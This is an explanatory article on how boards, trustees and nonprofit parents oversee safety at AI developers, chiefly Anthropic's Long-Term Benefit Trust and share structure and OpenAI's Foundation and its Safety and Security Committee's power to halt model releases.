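# Non-executive oversight of safety at private AI developers

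## Boards, trustees and the safety remit of an AI company

Non-executive oversight of safety means that people with no executive role at an AI company supervise how it handles dangerous technology. These overseers, whatever their titles, may sit on the company's board, on a board committee or on a separate body of trustees. Their job is to hold the managers to a safety mandate, a written duty to limit the harm the company's AI may do to the public. This duty may appear in a charter, a trust deed, a policy or a legal agreement.

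The two best-known cases are Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. A body of trustees elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Both companies are private in the sense that investors own them rather than a state, so the term also covers companies listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic, for example, priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026, with trading on Nasdaq to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

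### Who answers to whom

Shareholders own the company and elect its board of directors. The board picks the chief executive and supervises the leadership team, who hire and manage everyone else. In an AI company, managers decide from week to week what to train, how to test it and when it is ready for release. The board usually sees the larger decisions, but late.

A non-executive director is a board member who has no management job at the company. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in 2026, Anthropic listed seven directors, and only two of them worked for the company. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board.

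Directors, executive or not, normally answer only to shareholders. In the post that introduced its trust, Anthropic attributed this to directors' incentives. Shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and are the only ones who can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay them partly in shares, which ties directors' wealth to the share price. Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may put customers or the public ahead of shareholders, and the post takes no position on this. A director who protected the public at shareholders' expense might lose her seat at the next election even if the law allowed her to do it.

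### Why this may fail with AI

Anthropic bases its case for changing the arrangement on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people outside it who never agreed to it. Factory smoke is the usual example. Anthropic also cites the risk that banks create for the whole financial system and, among benefits, the gains that spread from education and research.

Anthropic next distinguishes people who deal with a company from the general public. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for a price or terms that cover what the exchange costs them, while the public has no contract with the company and so nothing to bargain with. On this argument, ordinary corporate accountability serves the public tolerably where externalities are small, and less well as they grow. Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be larger than any before, including national security risks,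 economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, but also enormous gains in health and safety. In other hazardous industries, law and social norms make up part of the shortfall in accountability, but Anthropic's last premise is that AI has moved too fast for either to catch up.

The company applies the argument only to rare and extreme cases. It holds that profit and public benefit usually align, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. Its example of a conflict is a choice between carefully checking a future model for catastrophic risks and being first to market.

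The externality argument is fairly standard economics and hard to dispute as a diagnosis, but it is weaker as a case for any particular remedy. The public lacks a voice in the company, and a handful of trustees will not necessarily provide one. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, trustees elect their successors, and the public votes for none of them. The argument also does not favour delay in itself. If benefits count as externalities, an overseer who blocks a useful model also makes people who had no say worse off.

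The premise about the law is also dated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that now affect companies' safety policies. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it, though what counts as a breach remains unclear. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. Someone who expects laws like these to become adequate has less need of a private substitute. For now, though, the laws leave most of the judgement about a model to the company that built it.

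### Four ways to change who directors answer to

The mildest remedy is a different corporate form. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the form allows a board to pursue all three at once. A board that held back a profitable model could therefore justify the decision to investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a passage from the filing that warns investors of decisions that may conflict with the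 company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

PBC status permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to anyone new, a large gap that Anthropic has pointed out. Shareholders still elect and remove directors. The other three devices are attempts to give someone else that power.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust under Delaware law. The trustees of a purpose trust must use what they hold to achieve a stated purpose, and the Trust's purpose is the same as the company's. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, unlike an ordinary trust, where trustees look after property for named people who can go to court if the trustees misuse it.

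The Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share, which carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors but no economic rights. An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote at its meetings, but a company may create classes of share that separate the two, and Anthropic has five classes. Founder LLC, the entity through which the seven co-founders vote, holds the single Class F share. This share also has no economic rights, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, these shares together carry the other 49.9% of the votes, so an investor who bought all of them still could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

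The last arrangement is a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders and exists for a charitable or public purpose, so if it controls a company, nobody owns the organisation that chooses the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation kept control in the October 2025 restructuring through its power to appoint all the company's directors. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two boards largely overlap.

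### What an overseer can actually do

An oversight body's legal form is a poor guide to its strength. Two trusts, or two board committees, can look alike on an organisation chart but give their members completely different powers when managers want to release a model and the overseers have doubts. It helps to distinguish four powers, because a body can hold any one of them without the others.

The power to choose and remove directors has the widest reach, but it is slow. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who wanted him gone would need directors willing to dismiss him, and might have to replace some first. They would also have to act through the board to stop a dangerous release, which could be over before a new board had met. Much of the value of this power probably comes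 from its influence on directors who know the trustees can remove them.

An overseer needs the power to demand information in order to use its other powers well. In the OpenAI safety framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, can require reports and information from the company's leadership. This is a stronger power than a right to receive what managers send. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the Trust received the company's reports on what a model could do and on the safeguards around it. The Trust's Class T share also entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, which is useful but carries no right to refuse them.

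A stop power is a right to delay or forbid a specified act, such as releasing a model, without directing how the work is done. Lawyers often draft it as a list of reserved matters, which are decisions that managers may not take without an overseer's consent. The SSC has such a power, which Fortune describes as a veto over safety decisions. OpenAI's framework goes beyond a veto by allowing the board both to reverse a decision and to "mandate a revised course of action". A board that uses the second power has begun to manage.

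An overseer may also have a right to advise, but its advice is not binding. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for consulting the Trust on changes to it. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and remaining risks and recommends next steps to the leadership, who may decide without it. The group serves management rather than overseeing it, but management could also decide without an overseer that had only advisory rights.

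### How common such bodies are

The most detailed count comes from the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, done at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework never mentions the matter, 25% that it covers it partially, and 90% that it covers it in comprehensive detail. One researcher did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

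Two of the criteria directly concern overseers. The first is whether the board oversees AI risk through a risk committee. The study found some provision for this at three companies: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Anthropic. The second is whether a body outside the board has an oversight role, and only Anthropic clearly had one. The table shows these scores beside each company's overall score for risk governance, which also covers areas such as audit, internal reporting and protection for staff who speak up.

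| Developer | Board-level risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 10% or less | 0% | 20% |

The count of three is generous because it includes Anthropic, which scored 25% for a board that approved the safety policy and received reports under it but had no designated risk committee. Only two companies satisfied the criterion in full. Google DeepMind's 10% for an outside body is based on a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework. The reference does not specify whether these bodies oversee or only advise. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a Frontier AI Governance Board, but the study rightly counts it as a management committee because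 its members are the general counsel and three executives responsible for AI or technology risk.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with a thin framework would score badly even if its board were vigilant, and strong promises would earn a high score even if the company did not keep them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results its framework had promised. Naver's 90% calls for caution for a different reason. The passage they quote to support it is a single clause that gives the final decision to the board or a risk management committee, and the rest of the company's governance scores poorly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, though this has no bearing on the four companies in the table.

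Even so, the broad finding is hard to dismiss. Nine of the twelve developers that had kept their promise to publish scored 10% or less on board oversight. Six other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI, had published nothing. It seems unlikely that companies scored poorly because they didn't know how to do better, since one that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%. The median was 20%, the widest such gap in the study.

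Some of this has changed since the study, which scored a May 2025 policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on Anthropic's board. The October 2026 prospectus then disclosed a board safety and risk committee, which the study had found missing. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, names the committee's members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. According to Anthropic, Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and later deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. Both men are non-executives who come from running or financing very large organisations, and neither has a background in AI research.

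How much the committee adds depends on which of the four powers it holds, and the Reuters report gives its members but not its duties. Under the study's method, a committee that appeared in a prospectus but not in the safety framework would earn no credit. That rule is harsh on a company that has appointed people to the job, but there is a reason for it, since the framework is where a developer publicly commits to what its overseers will see and decide before a model is released.

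## Anthropic's trust and its power to elect most directors

The Trust relies mainly on the power to elect and remove directors, one of the four powers an overseer can hold. Anthropic transferred this power to the Trust in steps between 2023 and 2026, and set up a second centre of power, Founder LLC, for its stock exchange listing. The usual summary that independent trustees control the board is roughly right as long as the trustees and the founders agree. If they disagree, the outcome depends on one of the seven board seats and on who can rewrite the Trust's powers.

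### From a planned committee to a majority

Anthropic planned for such a body almost from its founding. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 post introducing the Trust, the company wrote a "long-term benefit committee" into its Series A documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, so Anthropic used the interval to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and replaced the committee with a trust. A trust can own property, and the trustees hold a share in the company. Their say over directors is therefore a shareholder's right, which the board can't withdraw by passing a resolution.

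During its Series C round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter (the founding document that a company files with the state) to create the Class T stock, which it gave only to the Trust. At the same time, it created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones.

The number of directors the Trust could elect rose with time and with the money Anthropic raised, and the company promised it a majority within four years. The actual dates became public when Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. According to Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the Trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three of five from November. A reader's comment under it quotes one of the funding milestones, which required the board to determine that the company had raised $6 billion,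 so the board that the Trust was to oversee had a part in certifying that the Trust's power had grown.

In *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, Pasricha described the first stage, when the Trust controlled one of five board seats. The trustees elected Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The directors they had chosen became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. By then the board had grown to seven, so a majority required four directors instead of three.

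That was seventeen months after the charter first allowed it. A careful search for candidates could innocently explain the delay, since directors for a company growing this fast are presumably hard to recruit. But during those months Anthropic could truthfully say that its trustees had the right to elect most of the board, even though they had not yet done so. The delay also gives a rough idea of how long the Trust takes to fill a seat when there is no urgency.

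### What trustees can do with the share

The Trust is meant to have five trustees. They vote the Class T share as a unit and cannot sell it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk and its effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

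The trustees' formal power covers only the membership of the board. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a Lebanese news site's summary of the final prospectus, the Class T share carries no vote on ordinary matters put to all shareholders. The Trust does not run the company day to day or set strategy in the board's place, and the trustees have no vote on releasing a model.

The trustees also cannot tell a director what to do. A director owes her duties to the company and has to use her own judgement, whoever elected her. If the trustees dislike how she voted, they can replace her, which gives them influence over later votes but does not reverse the earlier one. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 post that it expects the board to make the important decisions, with most directors accountable to the Trust as well as to shareholders.

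The trustees' distance from management has reassured investors. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024) reports that he said it could not. The magazine points to OpenAI's unusual structure, in which directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, so any reason for dismissing a chief executive would have to take those interests into account.

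The difference in what directors owe, and to whom, is real, but the board could still dismiss the chief executive, because four of its seven votes would normally be enough. Israel's answer is most convincing if it means only that the Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive.

### Who votes at the listed company

Anthropic told investors that its five-class share structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

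| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |

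Class N shares keep the largest corporate investors out of most votes. Amazon, for example, holds Class N shares equal to 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, according to Financer, a consumer finance site. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer.

The number of votes the Class F share carries adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total, or about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 Class A votes. The extra-vote shares that founders of technology companies usually hold carry a fixed number of votes each, perhaps ten, so the founders' control shrinks as the company issues new stock or as they sell. Anthropic could double the number of Class A shares and its founders would still win every ordinary vote on which they agreed.

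Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides. Protos points out that any four can therefore direct the share, though some decisions need more than a simple majority. Libnanews reports that if the members fail to reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum. An evenly divided group of founders would therefore leave the decision to the other shareholders. Dario Amodei does not control the company alone, and in this respect control is less concentrated than at Meta or SpaceX.

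The founders' voting power is far out of proportion to their ownership. Each holds between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, including some options, according to prospectus figures reproduced by Financial Express. Together they hold about 1.7 billion, or roughly an eighth of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering. They may vote these shares individually, on top of the 50.1%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public.

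From the Trust's standpoint, the best argument for Founder LLC is the founders' small stakes. Without special votes, a founder with 2% would soon answer to fund managers who bought the shares for their returns. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and on that view they and the trustees protect the same mandate from the same pressure. But the founders include the company's chief executive and president, so the Trust, which exists to supervise managers, now operates alongside a body in which managers hold the votes.

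### Four seats or three

Press accounts of the listing disagree about how many directors the Trust elects. Most say that it elects a majority, which on a board of seven means at least four. HeadTopics, working from a CTV News story, reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of the votes. According to HeadTopics, the Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

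The two counts are consistent because there are four Class T seats, three of which the trustees can fill without asking anyone. Libnanews, working from the final prospectus, reports that Class T directors make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same majority in the October filing and warned that one of those seats is "trickier" than the others. HeadTopics compiles its stories partly with AI, so it would be a weak basis on its own for such an important rule, but Mowshowitz's separate reading makes it unlikely that HeadTopics garbled a simpler one.

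On its own, the Trust controls three of the seven votes. To get a fourth, it depends on a committee that HeadTopics expects the founders to control.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to let independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its directors, and KSL reports that the company uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The Trust's power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that can refuse one of the trustees' nominees.

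If managers can veto the seventh director, who holds the deciding vote, they will presumably reject anyone they expect to vote against them on something that matters. There is still a respectable case for requiring the trustees and the founders to agree on that seat. A director acceptable to both might carry more weight in a dispute than one who clearly belonged to either, and a few mistaken or captured trustees could not take over the company by themselves. Commercial arbitration often works this way, with each party naming one arbitrator and the two sides agreeing on the chair. But arbitration assumes parties of equal standing, and a safety mandate makes one side the supervisor of the other.

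Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by HeadTopics, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on issues such as safety only up to a point. The number of directors the Trust can elect indicates fairly precisely where that limit lies.

### A vote on delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model in two weeks, and a director proposes a three-month delay for further testing. Suppose too that the board votes on the proposal by simple majority, with all seven directors present. The Trust alone elects three of them (the Trust directors), shareholders elect another three (the shareholder directors), and the seventh is the joint director. The table shows four ways they might vote.

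| Who votes for the delay | First result | Who could change it, and how | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Trust directors and the joint director | Delay, 4–3 | The founders, by persuading one of the four or by changing the Trust's powers | Days to persuade, probably months to change powers |
| Three Trust directors only | Release, 4–3 | The trustees, by replacing the joint director with the nominating committee's consent | Too slow unless the committee agrees at once |
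| Two Trust directors and the joint director | Release, 4–3 | The trustees, by replacing the Trust director who voted against | Days to remove, weeks or longer to replace |
| Three Trust directors and one shareholder director | Delay, 4–3 | Founder LLC, by using its votes to replace the shareholder director | Probably weeks |

The first two rows differ only in the joint director's vote, and neither the founders nor the trustees can quickly reverse the result by removing that director on their own. The founders cannot do so because the committee can veto a removal but cannot start one. When a question splits the board along these lines, the joint director casts the deciding vote and so has more power over that question than anyone else at Anthropic.

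In the third row, the Trust has a remedy within its own control, since as the holder of one share it can remove the director by a single decision. But that would leave six directors split three to three. A motion to delay the release would fail on a tie, and the release would go ahead while the trustees looked for a replacement. If the company's rules instead required the board to approve each release, the same tie would block it. The trustees' power over a director is much more useful under the second rule, though their legal rights are identical under both.

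A new director also might not vote as the trustees hope. They can choose someone generally cautious, but getting her to promise how she will vote on a particular matter would undermine the independent judgement the law expects of her.

Within two weeks, then, the Trust can affect the outcome mainly by having already picked directors who would ask for the delay without prompting. The founders' power over the shareholder seats also takes time to use, but they would not need it in most disputes of this kind, because two of the directors in those seats are likely to be the chief executive and the president.

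### When the founders' share or the Trust's share lapses

The founders' control can end. According to Libnanews, the prospectus provides that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, making about eighteen months in total, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share and pays nothing for it. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

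Until then, the founders keep the same 50.1% voting share even if some of them leave. If four of the seven left, the remaining three would still hold that share, and two of them could direct it under the ordinary majority rule.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders elect the directors outside the Trust's seats and decide general questions. The Trust keeps its appointment rights. According to thezvi, the employees' Class E shares expire with the founders' share, and he expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. He also thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he's right, the trustees will have the most power only after the decisions they were meant to oversee have been made. He describes the Trust as better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety, which would matter more once the founders were no longer there.

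At the same time, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer who can replace only a third of the seats each year needs two annual meetings to win a majority. Anthropic wants this protection just as outside shareholders gain votes. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards, on the ground that directors who face election every year pay more attention to shareholders.

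The Class T share could also lapse, or pass to someone with no commitment to the Trust's purpose. The filing provides for both, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even then, KSL reports, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But the Trust would have lost its power to elect directors. If the Class T share ended while the founders' share was still in force, Founder LLC would presumably have the decisive vote on the whole board, and directors with a duty to the public would depend on the managers they supervised for their seats.

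### The failsafe amendment

All of this assumes that the Trust keeps its current powers. From the beginning, Anthropic has had a failsafe amendment, a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change those powers without the trustees' consent.

The designers explained their reasons in the 2023 post. They regarded the Trust as an experiment and expected to find faults in it. They thought the trustees would agree to most changes, either with the board or with the other shareholders, but they wanted a way to make changes if the trustees refused. Anthropic also made the rule stricter as the Trust's power grew, because it expected to have more experience, less need to adjust the design and more at stake by then.

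The worry behind this is reasonable. Trustees choose their own successors, so a few people who became incompetent or developed strange views about their mission could otherwise control a very large company indefinitely, with no remedy short of a lawsuit.

Stein-Perlman objected that shareholders may be able to override the Trust so easily that it is powerless. Anthropic cites the Trust as a reason to believe that it will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. But if shareholders can change or abolish the Trust's powers, it can restrain them only for as long as they tolerate it. In 2024 Anthropic had published neither the Trust agreement nor the size of the majorities needed to change those powers, so outsiders could not check whether the trustees could do anything that shareholders disliked. Stein-Perlman argued that the burden of proof lay with Anthropic and that it had not shown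 the Trust to have real power, though he did not claim to have shown that the Trust was powerless.

The charter Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware contained the missing numbers. Before November 2025, shareholders could meet the threshold with either a majority of the founders' shares plus a majority of certain early investors' preferred shares, or 75% of the voting power. According to Longterm Wiki, an AI-checked reference site, the 75% count excluded non-voting preferred stock and the Class T share itself. From November 2025, a year after the charter allowed the Trust to elect a majority of directors, the second option required 85%. Stein-Perlman also found several protections for the Trust in the charter, which seemed to him consistent with a company trying to give it some real independence.

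A threshold of 85% would be hard to reach if shareholders disagreed, but they are most likely to agree when safety is expensive, which is when the Trust matters most. If directors held back a model worth billions, nearly every investor would lose money at once. A block of more than 15% could protect the Trust in such a case if its holders cared about something besides the share price, and the founders were the obvious candidates. Settling the dispute would require a list of who held the votes, as well as the percentages.

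Part of that list emerged in 2024, when Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and that their holdings would not count towards a majority to rewrite the Trust's rules. There was therefore already less reason than it seemed to fear that the two investors would end the Trust.

The listing has changed who the shareholders are, so the old percentages cannot be assumed to apply. Libnanews notes that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment. On thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E shares, and the number of votes each person has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The share of those votes the founders would need still matters, because a bare majority would be much easier to win than three-quarters.

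This partly supports both Stein-Perlman and the Trust's designers. Outside investors appear unable to dismantle the Trust by themselves, which was the danger Anthropic most often said it was guarding against. But Stein-Perlman's central point holds, because the Trust's power depends on other people's consent. It is now clearer that those people are the managers the Trust oversees and the staff who work for them.

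Delaware law may be another obstacle for the founders. A Delaware company can ordinarily amend its charter only after the board proposes the change and shareholders vote on it. If that rule applies to the failsafe, four directors loyal to the Trust could refuse to propose a change, and the founders would need the joint director's support before they could begin. However, some of the Trust's powers may rest on its own agreement rather than on the charter, and changing those might not require the board.

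The employees are the other check, and it's hard to know how they would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety, and those who have pledged the most to charity have the most influence. But they still have an interest in a high share price, because it would let them give more. The nearest precedent is also discouraging for the trustees. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the staff, many of whom held valuable equity, joined investors in pressing for his return, and he was back within five days.

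## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release of a model without first replacing anyone on the company's own board, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. The value of this power depends on the committee's independence from the company, and OpenAI has published little about how the committee uses its powers.

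### What the Foundation owns and controls

For years OpenAI ran its business through a limited liability company controlled by a nonprofit. In October 2025 it converted that business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company after the conversion, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Employees and other investors hold the rest.

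The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of share, the Class N common stock, regardless of the size of its stake. This stock works much like Anthropic's Class T share. As long as the Foundation holds it, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to the restructuring.

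New investors can therefore shrink the Foundation's stake without weakening its control of the board, and they probably already have. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, calculates that the stake fell to 22.3%, or about $190 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

The agreement gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director. A clause restricting new stock that carries a vote on directors exempts Class B shares, which also suggests this. Even if investors have that right, they could not choose the replacement.

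The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N stock, create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, or amend its charter in ways that harm the Class N holder in particular. These requirements protect the company's structure rather than the public, since none of them covers how the company trains or releases models.

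OpenAI's shareholders have no equivalent of Anthropic's failsafe amendment. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, so investors who wanted to end the Foundation's control would have to persuade its directors to give it up.

### From an advisory panel to a committee that can halt a release

The first version of the SSC was weak. OpenAI announced it in late May 2024, as it began training a new frontier model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists its leaders as three non-executive directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Senior employees also joined, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training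 new model*. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and could consult outsiders such as Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency.

The panel was not much of a check on Altman, the chief executive, because he was a member and it could only advise. In September 2024, OpenAI rebuilt it as an independent committee of the board. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

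When OpenAI restructured a year later, the committee stayed with the Foundation, and the company agreed by contract to be bound by the committee's decisions. If OpenAI had moved the committee into the new public benefit corporation, its members would have answered to a board that must normally weigh shareholders' interests.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the restructuring. They secured 20 commitments in return for not objecting. The table lists those related to safety, mostly from the California agreement. The last column shows what each one leaves open.

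| Subject | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security | The contract is not public |
| Stop power | The SSC may require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether a halt can extend to training or internal use |
| Directors' priorities | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Who decides what counts as a safety issue |
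| Separate membership | The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more Foundation director must also stay off it | The other SSC members may sit on both boards |
| Observation | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the directors' regular information and anything further they get on AI safety | The right belongs only to the chair |
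| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state | Notice is not a veto |

OpenAI must also notify California in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets the same one-year deadline for a second Foundation-only director and requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

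The rule on directors' priorities is the most unusual of these. A PBC's directors normally have to weigh shareholders' interests against other interests, but this rule bars them from considering shareholders' interests on safety and security issues. Directors could vote to hold back a profitable model without showing that the delay made commercial sense, and they would break the rule if they argued for release because investors needed the revenue.

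The rule excludes shareholders' returns as a reason for early release, but a director could still get around it honestly. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that early release serves this mission, because people gain from the product or because a more careless competitor might otherwise be first.

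The rule's effect also depends on what directors classify as a safety question. They might treat a launch date, or the amount of computing power set aside for monitoring, as a business question with some safety implications, and then the ordinary balancing would apply. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", either for this rule or for the SSC's approval right. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the contract.

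### How a halt would work

Before OpenAI releases a new model, its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees their decision. The framework has two main thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

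The committee therefore gets involved after managers have formed a view, and managers supply most of what it knows. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had many times asked for information or more data before what he called the "final review" of a model, and that waiting for the answers had delayed releases. Asking for more information is probably the committee's most practical tool, because it can do so whenever it isn't satisfied, without accusing anyone of recklessness.

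If the answers do not reassure the committee, it can require changes, such as tighter filters on what the model will do or a release to fewer users. It can do this even if the model meets every threshold in the framework, so managers cannot overcome an objection by showing that they followed their own policy. The committee can also halt the release.

A halt keeps the model away from customers, but it is less clear whether it would require OpenAI to stop training the model or to stop its own staff from using it. The California agreement describes the committee's powers as "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee's remit is wider, covering safety practices in development and deployment. Its approval right may be equally broad, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract.

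The agreement does not specify who could reverse a halt. The company's managers and directors presumably could not, since that would make the approval right meaningless. But the SSC gets its authority from the Foundation's board, which could presumably take some of it back or change the committee's members. A material change to the committee's authority would require advance notice to California, though replacing a member might not. A halt would therefore last roughly as long as the Foundation's board supported it. In September 2026, nine of that board's ten members were also directors of the company, which would want to release the model.

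### The committee's record in 2026

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the SSC does something. He said that on two occasions the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. He was under oath, which gave him good reason to be accurate, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's Trust, which has no equivalent power, has done as much. But he did not say which models were delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has so far asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

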